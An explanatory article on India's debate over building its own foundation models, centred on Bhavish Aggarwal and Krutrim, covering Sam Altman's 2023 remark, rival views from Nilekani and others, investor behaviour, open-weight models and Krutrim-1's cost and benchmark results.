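# Bhavish Aggarwal and India's debate over building its own foundation models

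## Altman's 2023 remark and Aggarwal's case for an Indian model

Since 2023 Indian founders, investors and officials have argued over whether India should build its own foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Those that work with text, such as the models behind ChatGPT, are called large language models (LLMs). Bhavish Aggarwal of Ola, the ride-hailing company, is the founder most closely tied to the case for building. The debate began with a question at a newspaper's conference, some months before he joined it.

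### The exchange in Delhi

On 7 June 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, spoke in New Delhi at an event held by the *Economic Times*. Rajan Anandan, an investor and former head of Google India, asked him whether he saw room for an Indian startup to build foundation models. Analytics Drift's *Sam Altman Says His Remarks About Possibility of Indian Model Like ChatGPT* has the rest of the question: where could three very smart Indian engineers, with $10 million each and not $100 million, build something substantial? (Altman later spoke simply of "$10 million", and that is the sum that stuck.)

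DailyAI quoted Altman as saying it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models" and then, "You shouldn't try, and it's your job to like trying anyway." He added that he believed both things. The "like" is only a spoken filler, but Analytics Drift reported the remark as a responsibility to "enjoy trying".

*OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research* (Phartiyal, 2023) reports that Altman said at the same event that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea", so he was not telling India to stay out of AI either. He was mostly thinking of using AI in public services such as health care.

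Anandan thanked him and said that Indians did intend to try. Two days later CP Gurnani, chief executive of the IT services company Tech Mahindra, wrote on Twitter that Altman had called it pretty hopeless for Indian companies to compete, and added "CHALLENGE ACCEPTED". About four million people saw the post. It left out the $10 million figure and Altman's comment about trying anyway, which made his remark seem to be about Indians rather than small budgets.

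Altman responded on 10 June. He wrote that the question had been about competing with OpenAI on $10 million, which he still thought would not work, and added, "i still said try!" He thought the better question was what a startup could do that nobody had done before. His clarification is fair about the budget but slightly overstates his encouragement, since his original answer also included "you shouldn't try".

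The remark drew attention again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek said that its new model had cost only $5.6 million to train. Tom's Hardware (2025) collected posts ridiculing Altman for having written off teams with about that much money. On 5 February he was in India again, on stage with the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. According to Storyboard18, he said that his old comment had perhaps lost its context, but that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models. (A frontier model is a foundation model among the most capable in the world at the time.) He said that the change since then was distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and that small models and reasoning models were now "doable", though not cheap. Vishwakarma's *Sam Altman clarifies 'India's AI efforts hopeless' remark* includes his most widely quoted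 line, that "India should be a leader in this space".

Altman went further in an interview published the next day. In Hindustan Times' *AI Like The Wheel, Fire, Industrial Revolution, Farm Revolution* (2025), the editor asked about frontier models, and Altman replied that they could now be built at far lower cost and that "India will build great models". This is hard to reconcile with what he had told the minister. A year later, at the India AI Impact Summit, he called India "well positioned to lead in AI", which *'India well positioned to lead and shape AI', says Sam Altman* (Padmanabhan, 2026) described as a notable shift. By then 100 million Indians used ChatGPT every week. A chief executive's praise for his second-largest market is weak evidence of what that market can build. His remarks to Vaishnaw about cost are stronger evidence, and they don't contradict much of his 2023 answer, because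 he conceded that small models were feasible but said frontier models remained expensive.

### Four ways to get a model

The word "build" covers several different things in this debate. A country that wants to use LLMs has roughly four choices:

- It can train a model from scratch, which means setting all of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by its own training run. A rough measure of the size and cost of such a run is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Kallappa, Kamble and colleagues (2025), in *Krutrim LLM*, give about 10²³ for the first model from Aggarwal's company.
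- It can fine-tune, that is, train an existing model further for a language or a task. The usual starting point is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines.
- It can host a model, its own or somebody else's, by running it on Indian servers and selling access.
- It can buy access from a company abroad, and never hold the parameters at all.

People who study the field sometimes blur the line between pre-training a model from scratch and fine-tuning an existing one. In *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs*, Vaidya, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 400 LLMs and found 28 usable in Indic languages such as Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. Meta, Google and OpenAI had made half of them, and three Indian companies had made five. Vaidya and colleagues list one of the Indian models, OpenHathi from the startup Sarvam AI, as pre-trained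 from scratch in one place and as fine-tuned from Meta's Llama, whose licence it inherits, in another. The two methods differ greatly in cost, so a claim to have built an Indian model means little until we know which one the builder used.

"Sovereign AI" is AI that a country can build or run without depending on foreign firms, though people who use the term disagree about which parts must be domestic. The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, gives selected model builders subsidised computing power. The government approved it in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.25 billion. A crore is ten million.

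### Aggarwal's answer to Altman

Aggarwal graduated in computer science from IIT Bombay in 2008, co-founded Ola Cabs soon afterwards and started Ola Electric in 2017. In December 2023 he launched Krutrim, Sanskrit for "artificial", to build AI models, cloud infrastructure and chips in India. By May 2026 the company had repositioned itself as a cloud services provider, according to Rediff's *How Krutrim Became India's First AI Unicorn* (2026).

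Aggarwal made his fullest case in an interview with the news agency ANI, published on 7 July 2024. India Tribune's *One day, we'll say 'tumse nah ho payega'* carries part of the interview, including his reply to Altman. Aggarwal said Altman had come to India and told Indians "tumse na ho payega", Hindi for "you won't be able to do it". He said Indians would one day go to the Bay Area and say the same back, once they had made themselves capable. He called Altman's remark "genuinely wrong", admitted that it hurt his ego, and attributed it to a "white man burden" syndrome in Californian technology.

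The paraphrase leaves out "it's your job to like trying anyway" and, like Gurnani's post, the $10 million. The figure matters because Aggarwal wanted a company with its own data centres and chips, not three engineers and a small budget, and Altman had not said whether such a company could compete. Aggarwal's reasons for wanting one do not depend on Altman's remark and concern India's data, its culture, its control over the technology and its share of the industry's value.

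### The share of the industry

Indian IT services companies, Aggarwal told ANI, have a market capitalisation of $300 billion, in a global software and computing industry worth $20 trillion. He called that two per cent. The division gives

$$\frac{300 \text{ billion}}{20{,}000 \text{ billion}} = 0.015,$$

or 1.5%. Two per cent would be $400 billion, a third more than the companies' actual worth on his own figures.

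The rounding doesn't weaken his argument, since a smaller share makes the complaint stronger. The comparison is loose, though, because market capitalisation rises and falls with share prices, and Aggarwal did not say which firms make up his $20 trillion. An Indian engineer's work for an American company also counts towards the American company's value. But his point is precisely that India has benefited from the IT services boom while owning very little of the industry.

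Aggarwal's argument is weaker when it moves from there to foundation models. He argues that AI will change the rules in every industry, so shares of value can change again and India should take a larger one. But India could also do that with products that run on other people's models. This is close to the view of Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani, who championed India as the world's AI use-case capital, according to Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026).

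An Indian model would also need paying customers. A Bloomberg column in ThePrint, *India is the AI world's most valuable unpaid intern*, notes that India has the second-largest user base of both ChatGPT and Claude, the assistant of the American company Anthropic, but yields only a fraction of their revenue. An Indian model sold mainly to Indians would start with the same customers. Their spending may be catching up, as Anthropic's annualised revenue from Claude in India doubled between October 2025 and June 2026. But in July 2024, Aggarwal had shown that India's share was small without showing that owning a model would increase it.

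### Data and "techno-colonialism"

Aggarwal's argument about data made headlines. He said India produces 20% of the world's data but stores only a tenth of it at home. The rest, he argued, goes to data centres abroad, mostly owned by big technology companies, which process it into AI and sell it back to Indians in dollars. He called this "techno-colonialism" and compared it to the East India Company taking cotton out of India and bringing cloth back. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, later made a similar comparison when he warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" (Business Standard, *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, 2026).

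Aggarwal gave no measurement for the 20%. ThePrint's *Ola founder coins term 'techno-colonialism'* reports his explanation that Indians are 20% of the world's population and, being young, each produce more data. Business Today's *Ola's Bhavish Aggarwal says foreign cos 'siphoning off' India's data* also presents the figure as a reflection of population. The figure is therefore an inference from population, and it is slightly high even as a population share, since Kallappa and colleagues at his own company put India at 18% of humanity. If young Indians do produce more data each, India's share of the data would be higher than its share of the population, but he gave no figure per person. About seven months before he presented the 20% as a fact about the world's data, he had used it as a target for training data. Inc42's *Can Bhavish Aggarwal's Krutrim Take On ChatGPT* reported him saying at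 Krutrim's launch that about 20% of the data in AI models *should* be Indian, to match the population.

Measured shares of text are very different. Kallappa and colleagues put Indic languages at 1% of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Vaidya and colleagues put ten languages combined at less than 0.5%, with Hindi, which has over 500 million speakers in India, at about 0.2%. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts Hindi at 3.77% of all web pages, about nineteen times its share of Common Crawl, but at only 0.75% for the million most visited sites.

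| What the figure counts | Share | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| World's data produced in India | 20% | Aggarwal's inference, in ThePrint |
| World population living in India | 18% | Kallappa and colleagues |
| Google's multilingual version of Common Crawl, Indian languages | 7.72% | Vaidya and colleagues |
| All web pages, Hindi only | 3.77% | OBDILCI |
| Wikipedia articles, 25 languages of the subcontinent | 2.05% | Vaidya and colleagues |
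| Common Crawl, Indic languages | 1% | Kallappa and colleagues |
| Common Crawl, ten languages added up | 0.47% | Vaidya and colleagues |

These figures do not refute Aggarwal's, because they count something else. India could produce a fifth of the world's data and still supply half a per cent of the text in Common Crawl, since few payments, voice notes, videos or private messages reach a public web archive. Indians also write a great deal in English, which counts of Indic languages leave out. Much of the Bengali and Urdu in these counts, however, comes from Bangladesh and Pakistan.

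But that reconciliation considerably weakens the colonial comparison. Data stored on a foreign server is not necessarily in a training set, and if most of the data India exports is not text that LLMs learn from, then foreign models are not made from it the way cloth is made from cotton. In the same interview, Aggarwal himself complained that ChatGPT handles Indian topics poorly because most Indian data is not on the internet. It is hard to argue that foreign models are made from Indian data if they contain so little of it.

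India lost the cotton it exported, but an Indian company can still copy any public text that OpenAI has copied. A commentary in Fortune (2023), written in reply to Altman, proposed that India train a large model on such public-domain data. Aggarwal similarly wanted Indians to own their data and share it openly, with privacy protected, on the pattern of the country's digital public infrastructure, such as the payments system UPI. OpenAI could use any data in the public domain as freely as Krutrim could.

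A better version of the argument is about the data that users generate. When a hundred million people talk to a chatbot every week, their questions and corrections can help its owner improve it, and a rival cannot copy them. The Bloomberg column in ThePrint makes this case, and similarly describes India exporting raw material cheaply and buying back finished models at a premium. But it concludes that India should bargain with foreign companies, and that this should take priority over building foundation models. It proposes that the government ask these companies for computing power, researcher training and disclosure of their training data, and consider revenue sharing.

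### Culture

"It'll culturally subsume us if we don't build our own AI," Aggarwal told ANI. He said ChatGPT's answers about India come from the *New York Times*. At Krutrim's launch he had complained that foreign models produce "a caricature of India", including in how they draw a woman's saree. Krutrim had therefore hired people with doctorates in Sanskrit to direct its training toward primary sources such as the Vedas, the Ramayana and the Mahabharata, and was starting to do the same for other languages.

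The shares of text above support him here, as do developers' choices in using that text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), and Hindi was the only Indic language among the seven it supported besides English. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits Indian words into too many of them if it was designed for English, which makes a model slower and less accurate in Hindi or Tamil. Vaidya and colleagues found a significant gap between English and Indian languages in the studies they reviewed. Most of the test sets were translated from English, so they could hardly detect a caricature.

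The evidence does not settle whether a new model is the right solution. Fine-tuning an existing model is far cheaper, and several Indian groups had already tried it with Llama and Google's Gemma. Kallappa and colleagues object that the resulting models mostly handle one or two languages and lack knowledge of India. They are judging alternatives to their own company's product, but their objection is plausible, since a little extra training on an English-centred model may not add much knowledge. Foreign developers can also close some of the gap. Altman told the Delhi audience in 2023 that GPT-4 was already "pretty good" at the top 20 languages, and that OpenAI would push further.

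Indian developers also face a shortage of Indian-language text. Krutrim's first model was trained on about two trillion tokens, of which Kallappa and colleagues count "hundreds of billions" as Indic, so more than half of the training data was not Indic. Preferring Sanskrit is also an editorial choice. Aggarwal wanted to get past both the *New York Times* and "some Indian opinion about our sources", but much of what Indians would want a model to know about India, including about sarees, is in the modern languages and not in the Vedas. His culture argument is still the best supported of the four when taken as an argument for Indian data and testing.

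### Control

Aggarwal's last argument is that India must own every layer. "Data centers and the cloud cannot be outside of India," he said, and Krutrim would build what he called the full stack, meaning the models, the cloud that runs them and the chips inside it. Krutrim would design the chips but leave the manufacturing to Tata and others, as Nvidia leaves its own to outside factories. He thought it strategically important for India to have chip factories, and suggested using Taiwan's industry in the meantime.

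Hosting a foreign model in India would address only part of Aggarwal's complaint. OpenAI (2026) announced in February 2026 that it will rent capacity in data centres belonging to Tata Consultancy Services, starting at 100 megawatts, and run its most advanced models there. It describes the partnership as building "sovereign AI capabilities". The arrangement addresses Aggarwal's concern about storage, because Indian data can stay in India, but OpenAI keeps the models' parameters and remains subject to American law.

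The difference became practical four months later, on 12 June 2026, when the US government, citing security, ordered Anthropic to withhold its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models from foreign nationals. Anthropic shut them off worldwide. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (2026) describes Indian developers losing access overnight, a day after Tata Consultancy Services announced that it would train 50,000 employees on Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban applied to foreign users both inside and outside the United States. Because it was based on nationality, hosting the models on a server in Mumbai would not have protected Indian users' access.

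So hosting a closed foreign model in India does not answer the control argument, but hosting an open-weight one answers much of it, because nobody can recall a file that an Indian company has already downloaded. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, drew that conclusion during the shutdown and urged India to adopt smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. The developer of a downloaded model can still withhold the next version, which gives a country that can train its own models an advantage. Training them would require chips, and Aggarwal's plan, which included Taiwanese help, left India dependent on foreigners for those for some time. The shutdown lasted about two weeks. It showed that the danger he described in 2024 was real, but it is weak evidence on whether avoiding that danger is worth the cost of a full stack.

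Aggarwal called the stack a vision for 10 to 20 years, with the pieces coming one by one, but he wanted the model much sooner. Krutrim had released its first model, a small one, four months earlier. He said his ambition was now a frontier model, "a chat GPT-type model in about a year or so", which meant around July 2025. A ChatGPT-type model was by then not quite the same as a frontier model, since ChatGPT had come out in late 2022 and the leading models had improved since.

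## Founders and investors for and against building

At a Meta summit in October 2024, three months after Aggarwal spoke of having a ChatGPT-type model in about a year, Nandan Nilekani of Infosys advised Indians not to build one. Nilekani had earlier led the creation of Aadhaar, the biometric identity system through which Indians claim many public services. He said India's goal should not be "one more LLM", and added, "Let the big boys in the (Silicon) Valley do it." NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Criticises "Awesome" Nandan Nilekani's "Wrong" Stance On AI* (2025) quotes his alternative, which was for Indians to use the Valley's models to create synthetic data, build small language models quickly and train them on "appropriate data".

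### Nilekani's plan

Synthetic data is text generated by one model to train another. Suppose a developer wants a model that answers farmers' questions in Marathi. A large model can generate thousands of questions and answers, people who know the language and the crops can remove the bad ones, and the developer can train a small model on the rest. The large model's owner has already paid to develop its general abilities, and the small model is cheap to run. If the owner is a foreign company and later withdraws the large model, the developer still has the data and the small model.

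The method works worst where the large model is weakest, usually in the smaller Indian languages. But companies that train from scratch have the same trouble. Suri (2025) notes in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* that Sarvam turned to synthetic data because it could not get enough good Indian data.

In December 2024 Nilekani told reporters that "foundation models are not the best use of your money," according to Business Today's *'If India has $50 billion to spend...'* (2024). He said India should spend $50 billion on computing power, infrastructure and AI cloud, which he called the raw materials and engines of the game. The sum was hypothetical, since it is forty times the budget of the IndiaAI Mission.

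*India's Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions* (Palit and Kaur, 2026) puts research spending at 0.6% of GDP in India and 2.4% in China. A general model would therefore compete for limited funds with better public services and the applications that Nilekani wants. Palit and Kaur also cite K. Krithivasan, chief executive of Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), who saw no huge advantage in an Indian LLM when powerful models were already available. Their historical warnings are less convincing. They point to Semiconductor Complex, a state chipmaker founded in 1976 that fell short of its aims, and to Indian video apps that failed to replace TikTok. Those apps needed a mass audience, whereas a model builder can support itself with contracts from companies and the state.

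Singapore has tried something close to Nilekani's plan. Its national programme, AI Singapore, judged training from scratch too expensive and instead trained existing models further. The resulting model, Sea-Lion, handles 13 languages, including Tamil. Palit and Kaur report that large companies in the region, such as Indonesia's GoTo, have adopted it.

Nilekani restated his case in August 2026. IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) quotes him as saying that infrastructure, by which he meant larger models, more chips and more data centres, "eventually gets commoditised" and that value then moves to applications. This fits awkwardly with his advice of December 2024, because if computing power is going to be a commodity, India will earn little by owning it and could rent it from the cheapest provider.

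Nilekani could answer that a country may want its own power stations for security, even though electricity is a commodity. But Aggarwal makes the same argument for owning models, so Nilekani would need a reason to apply it only to data centres. A fairly good reason is that India can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing, which it can't do with a data centre.

Nilekani and Aggarwal therefore agree on more than their reputations suggest. Both want large Indian data centres and an Indian AI cloud. Krutrim was already selling cloud services by the end of 2024 (Krishnanand, *Yearender 2024*, 2024), so Aggarwal's company could have profited from Nilekani's spending plan. They disagree over whether Indians should train general models to run in those data centres, because they differ on how secure India's access to the technology is. Aggarwal expects foreigners to use their control of it against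 India, whereas Nilekani told a Bloomberg forum in October 2026 that nobody can keep it to themselves, that many more chips will come and that AI is not a winner-take-all business (IANS, *India will lead in how AI is diffused, delivered*, 2026).

### The case for learning to train

Manish Gupta, who directs Google Research India, objected to Nilekani's advice at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2024. "He is not preaching what he practised," Gupta said. With Aadhaar, Nilekani had built the foundations first and left the use cases for later. Nilekani made his remark about the $50 billion in response to Gupta.

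The comparison with Aadhaar helps Gupta in one respect, because a general system can prove useful in ways its builders never planned, and requiring use cases first would rule such systems out. Aadhaar is also good evidence that Indians can build a large public system, but it is weak evidence that India should build its own foundation model. India can rent or download a language model, whereas it could not have rented an identity register from abroad. Aadhaar also has no competitor, while a general model can lose its customers to a better one within months.

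In January 2025, Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the American AI search company Perplexity, praised Nilekani on X but said he was wrong to push Indians to "ignore model training skills" and build only on existing models. Srinivas said it was "essential to do both". He also thought India was repeating his own mistake at Perplexity by assuming that training would be exorbitantly expensive. He offered to help anyone "obsessed enough" to try.

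Srinivas slightly misstates Nilekani, whose plan includes training small models. Under that plan, India would not practise pre-training at scale, which means choosing the mix of data, keeping thousands of chips working together and noticing early when a run is going wrong. People mostly learn this by doing it, and those who want to do it leave India. Suri cites a survey by the think tank MacroPolo, which found that nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, while almost 20% stayed in 2022. Serious training work at home might keep more of them. The same figures are also a problem for Srinivas's argument, because a company that wanted to start in 2025 had few such people to hire.

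His skills argument does not depend on the Indian model being the best or making money, because engineers can become good by building a mediocre one. That makes it a better argument for a public programme than for a private company, whose investors would pay to train engineers who then left for better offers.

Naveen Ashish, guest faculty in computer science at Berkeley, and Jaijit Bhattacharya, president of the Centre for Digital Economy Policy Research, wrote a longer reply to Nilekani. In Outlook Business' *Why India Must Build Its Own Language Models*, they dispute the belief that an LLM needs unlimited computing power. Some of their examples do reduce the computation needed to train a model from scratch. In sparse attention, for instance, a model compares each word with only some of the others, and the optimiser Lion, a rule for adjusting parameters during training, needs less computation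 than the usual one.

Their other examples support Nilekani. Pruning removes redundant parts from an already trained large model. Q-LoRA fine-tunes an existing model by adjusting a small set of added numbers while keeping the rest compressed. Distillation needs a large "teacher" model. These techniques make it cheaper to adapt a foreign model but not to produce the original. The savings that do apply to training from scratch come from published research, which OpenAI and DeepSeek can also use. These savings may make an adequate Indian model affordable, but they do not help an Indian company catch up with those rivals.

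### What investors did

Rajan Anandan told Altman in 2023 that Indians intended to try to build foundation models. Six months later his firm, Peak XV Partners, invested in Sarvam together with Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. Matrix Partners India, an early investor in Ola, led a funding round for Krutrim in January 2024. These investments were in the tens of millions of dollars, and few other Indian funds later invested in foundation models.

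*Why Indian VCs won't fund foundational models*, a post on Manas Saloi's blog from the months after DeepSeek's success, attributes the reluctance to how venture funds work. A fund rarely puts more than 10% of its money into one company, so a $500 million fund could usually give a model builder at most $50 million. The builder would soon need more from much larger American or state-owned funds, but those funds can instead buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic, which have a global market. An Indian fund that invests early therefore risks being left with a company that nobody else will finance. Saloi adds that many investors he met doubted whether a company focused on Indic languages had enough paying customers.

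Saloi considers two other sources of money, company profits and the government. He rules out company profits because India has no trillion-dollar technology company like Google or Microsoft. But DeepSeek, his own example, grew out of a hedge fund worth far less than a trillion dollars, and a large Indian conglomerate could afford to spend as much as the fund did. When a reader asked about Tata and Infosys, he gave the better reason that service companies take few risks and would rather improve free models for their clients. He puts most hope in the government, which he wants to spend $1–2 billion a year, as it does on the space agency ISRO.

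Saloi thought Sarvam was the only venture-backed builder with a chance and guessed that it would end up working with the government. He dismissed Krutrim, arguing that a side project cannot compete with OpenAI and DeepSeek. At least one service company has since shown more interest than he expected. In June 2026, Outlook Business relayed a report that HCLTech was likely to lead Sarvam's next funding round.

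The American order that month against Anthropic's newest models changed what investors said more than what they proposed to fund. "It completely changes things," Aakrit Vaish, founder of the venture platform Activate, told Singh (2026) in *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future*. Vaish thought it strengthened the case for domestic AI, but he planned to encourage the companies he had invested in to rely less on a few frontier providers, and he expected startups to turn to open-source models. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, argued that talent and access to computing power matter more than capital. The Next Web presents Mohapatra's argument as doubt about whether India needs its own frontier models, but it is about what building them would take.

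Most of the people in this debate have money or a job at stake:

| Speaker | View of training general models in India | Business interest |
|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal | For | Founded Krutrim, which set out to sell models and now sells cloud services |
| Raghavan | For | Co-founded Sarvam, which builds Indian models |
| Nilekani | Against | Co-founded Infosys, and expects AI to bring it more work |
| Krithivasan | Sees no huge advantage | Chief executive of TCS, which became a partner of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
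| Gupta | For | Works for Google, which sells its own models and cloud services |
| Srinivas | For, alongside applications | Runs Perplexity, which sells AI search |
| Anandan and Mohapatra | Willing to back it | Their firms invested in Sarvam |

Gupta's view fits his employer's interest least well, because Google would lose customers to a good Indian model, though it also rents computing power to people who train their own models. Aggarwal's interest has shifted since 2024, when he needed customers to want an Indian model. As a cloud company, his business now earns fees whichever model they choose.

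### The strength of open-weight models

By December 2026 the best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Nilekani had assumed that the models worth borrowing were American when he spoke of the big boys in the Valley. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a combined index of tests. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, compared with 177 days for the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo.

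Other measures put the gap somewhat higher. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, finds a longer one in cybersecurity. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* puts open models 4–6 months behind on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Private tests are harder to prepare for, so the longer figure may be closer to the difference a user would notice. Raschka leaves out models that companies have not released, so the laboratories' real lead is larger. That matters little to an Indian business, which could not have bought those models anyway.

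This helps Nilekani's plan, because an Indian developer can now make synthetic data on Indian servers with a model a few months behind the frontier, and nobody can switch the model off. But the developer has to accept China as the main supplier of such models. Sridhar Vembu is ready to do so, though others in India may not be.

The effect on Aggarwal's case is mixed. A company that trains a general model in India has to persuade customers to prefer it to a free one that was close to the state of the art last summer, and few Indian companies could hope to match that. But Moonshot is an example of what he wanted to create. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes it as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources". So, as Srinivas suspected, a company can reach the frontier without OpenAI's budget. Moonshot still had far more resources than the three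 engineers in Anandan's question to Altman.

Downloading a model instead of training one also does not resolve Aggarwal's complaint about culture or Srinivas's about skills. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. An Indian company can run and adapt such a model, but it cannot check which accounts of India the model was trained on or reproduce the training.

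### Three points of disagreement

Founders and investors disagree about whether an Indian firm can afford to train a competitive model, whether local training serves Indian users better, and whether relying on foreign models is dangerous even when they run on Indian servers. Nobody in the debate opposes Indian data centres, better Indian-language data or training small models.

The cost of building a competitive model depends largely on what "competitive" means. Srinivas is probably right that many founders overestimate the cost of a good model, but Nilekani is right that a good model is hard to sell when a better one is free. The size of the proposals from those who want India to build suggests that they don't expect private money to be enough. In June 2026 Mohandas Pai, a technology investor and former finance chief of Infosys, called for a sovereign AI fund of ₹50,000 crore (about $5 billion)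 a year, plus a credit guarantee of about $21 billion for cloud infrastructure, hardware and chips. The fund would be roughly 24 times the IndiaAI Mission's annual budget, which averages about ₹2,074 crore over five years. The Next Web's calculation that the fund would quadruple annual spending is therefore too low.

Like the builders, Nilekani thinks India's biggest opportunity is AI that people can speak to in their own languages. They disagree about who has to train it. The founder of the TamilAI project writes in The Pioneer's *Why India needs its own LLMs* that people often ask him why anyone should build Tamil models when ChatGPT and Gemini already answer in Tamil. Foreign companies are also improving their models. Anthropic says it did so by collecting better training data in ten Indian languages. The claim is about its own product but is plausible, and it suggests that the old weakness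 came from the data rather than the developer's nationality.

Those ten are among the most widely spoken, but the constitution recognises 22 languages. Assamese, in which Ashish and Bhattacharya imagine a chatbot giving health advice, is not one of the ten. A foreign company has little commercial reason to support the smaller languages, and neither does an Indian one unless the state pays it. These languages are therefore a better argument for public funding than for Indian ownership.

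The shutdown of June 2026 intensified the dispute about dependence. Sarvam's chief executive warned Indians not to confuse access with ownership (Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026)). Vijay Rayapati, whose software company Atomicwork has most of its product engineers in Bengaluru, told Singh that any AI team not made up entirely of American citizens was now at a disadvantage. Indian customers lost only Anthropic's two newest models, and the company promised in a statement quoted by The Wire that its other models would stay available.

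Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, concludes, like the Bloomberg column in ThePrint, that India should bargain rather than build. He cites a survey in which 41% of Indian workers used AI almost every day, against 26% in China and 19% in the United States, and argues that no AI company can afford to lose such a market. Bargaining had some effect. By late June, American officials had assured India of continued access, according to the OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026). But Anthropic had not wanted to leave India. The US government cut off its customers, and a government acting on security grounds may not care much about a company's sales.

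Downloaded open-weight models may be enough protection for Nilekani's purposes. But if Moonshot and its Chinese rivals stopped publishing their best work, India would need people who know how to train a large model, and it could not develop that expertise quickly.

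## Krutrim's record from first model to cloud company

Aggarwal started Krutrim with private money and set out to build every layer himself, so its record is the most direct evidence on whether an Indian company could do that. Krutrim began training its first model in September 2023, according to the timeline in Krutrim AI Labs' *India's Frontier AI Research Lab*. This was three months after Altman's remark and three months before Aggarwal presented the company to the public. In January 2024, investors put in $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Ola Founder Bhavish Aggarwal Launches 'Krutrim AI'*. Krutrim had not yet opened its chatbot to the public.

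### What the first model cost

Krutrim-1 has 7 billion parameters. Its developers trained it from scratch on two trillion tokens and built a new tokenizer for English and Indic languages. Kallappa and colleagues report that when the Hindi training texts were mostly short, the model gave short answers or failed to learn the language properly. When the Gujarati texts were all long, it hardly learned Gujarati. Each language needed both short and long texts. Srinivas thought Indians would miss this kind of knowledge if they only built on other people's models.

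The cost of the run is easy to estimate. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (2\times10^{12}) = 8.4\times10^{22},$$

close to the 10²³ FLOP that Kallappa and colleagues report. They used Nvidia's H100 chips. Suppose that each chip did 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed. Then the run took

$$\frac{10^{23}}{4\times10^{14}} = 2.5\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

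or about 70,000 chip-hours. That is eleven days on 256 chips. If a chip rents for $4 an hour (an assumption, like the speed), the bill comes to about $280,000.

This figure covers one successful run and leaves out salaries, data, failed attempts and the later rounds of training, in which the developers added new material and taught the model to follow instructions. But even ten times as much would be $2.8 million, well below the $10 million that Altman called hopeless. So an Indian startup could afford to train a foundation model. Altman's answer was about competing with OpenAI, though, and that depends on how good the model was.

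### How good it was

Kallappa and colleagues compared Krutrim-1 on English tasks with the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 7B, a model of the same size. Krutrim-1 scored higher on 10 of the 16 tasks they list, with a reported average of 0.569 against 0.552. The 16 scores actually average 0.561 and 0.545. The paper mentions 17 tasks in one place, so a row may have been dropped. The lead is small and about the same either way. They left out Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, saying that both had used far more computation and did poorly on Indic languages. The first reason is fair for judging how well Krutrim used its chip time, but a customer choosing a model in 2024 would not have cared how much computation went into training Llama 3 or Mistral 7B, since both were free to download.

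The Indic results look much better. On a test of classifying reviews as positive or negative, Krutrim-1 scored 0.95 in Bengali, while GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored 0.50, the same as guessing. But GPT-3.5 scored 0.96 in Hindi, a related language, so its low Bengali score may come as much from how the researchers prompted it or read its answers as from weak Bengali.

Kallappa and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the same seven scores for translation as for recognising paraphrases, from 0.72 in Bengali down to 0.34 in Telugu. The two tests use different measures, so one set must be a copying error. They also write that Krutrim-1 beat GPT-3.5 on sentiment by more than 0.8 in Tamil and Telugu, but their own figures give 0.43 and 0.42.

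The most damaging evidence comes from the company itself. A year later Krutrim tested the first model again, beside its successor and some rivals:

| Test | Krutrim-1, first paper | Krutrim-1, retested | Mistral-NeMo | Krutrim-2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Indic | 0.94–0.97 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Paraphrase, Indic | 0.61–0.97 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Cause and effect, Indic | 0.83–0.89 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
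| Translation from English (IN22) | not tested | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| General knowledge, English (MMLU) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| School mathematics, English | not tested | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The two sets of Indic scores are not strictly comparable. For sentiment, the first paper gave the model three worked examples and covered eight languages, while the retest gave none and averaged scores across eleven. For cause and effect, the first paper measured how similar the model's text was to the right answer, while the retest counted how often the model chose the right one of two options. Krutrim-1 scored 0.51 on the retest, about the same as guessing, which was not apparent from the similarity score.

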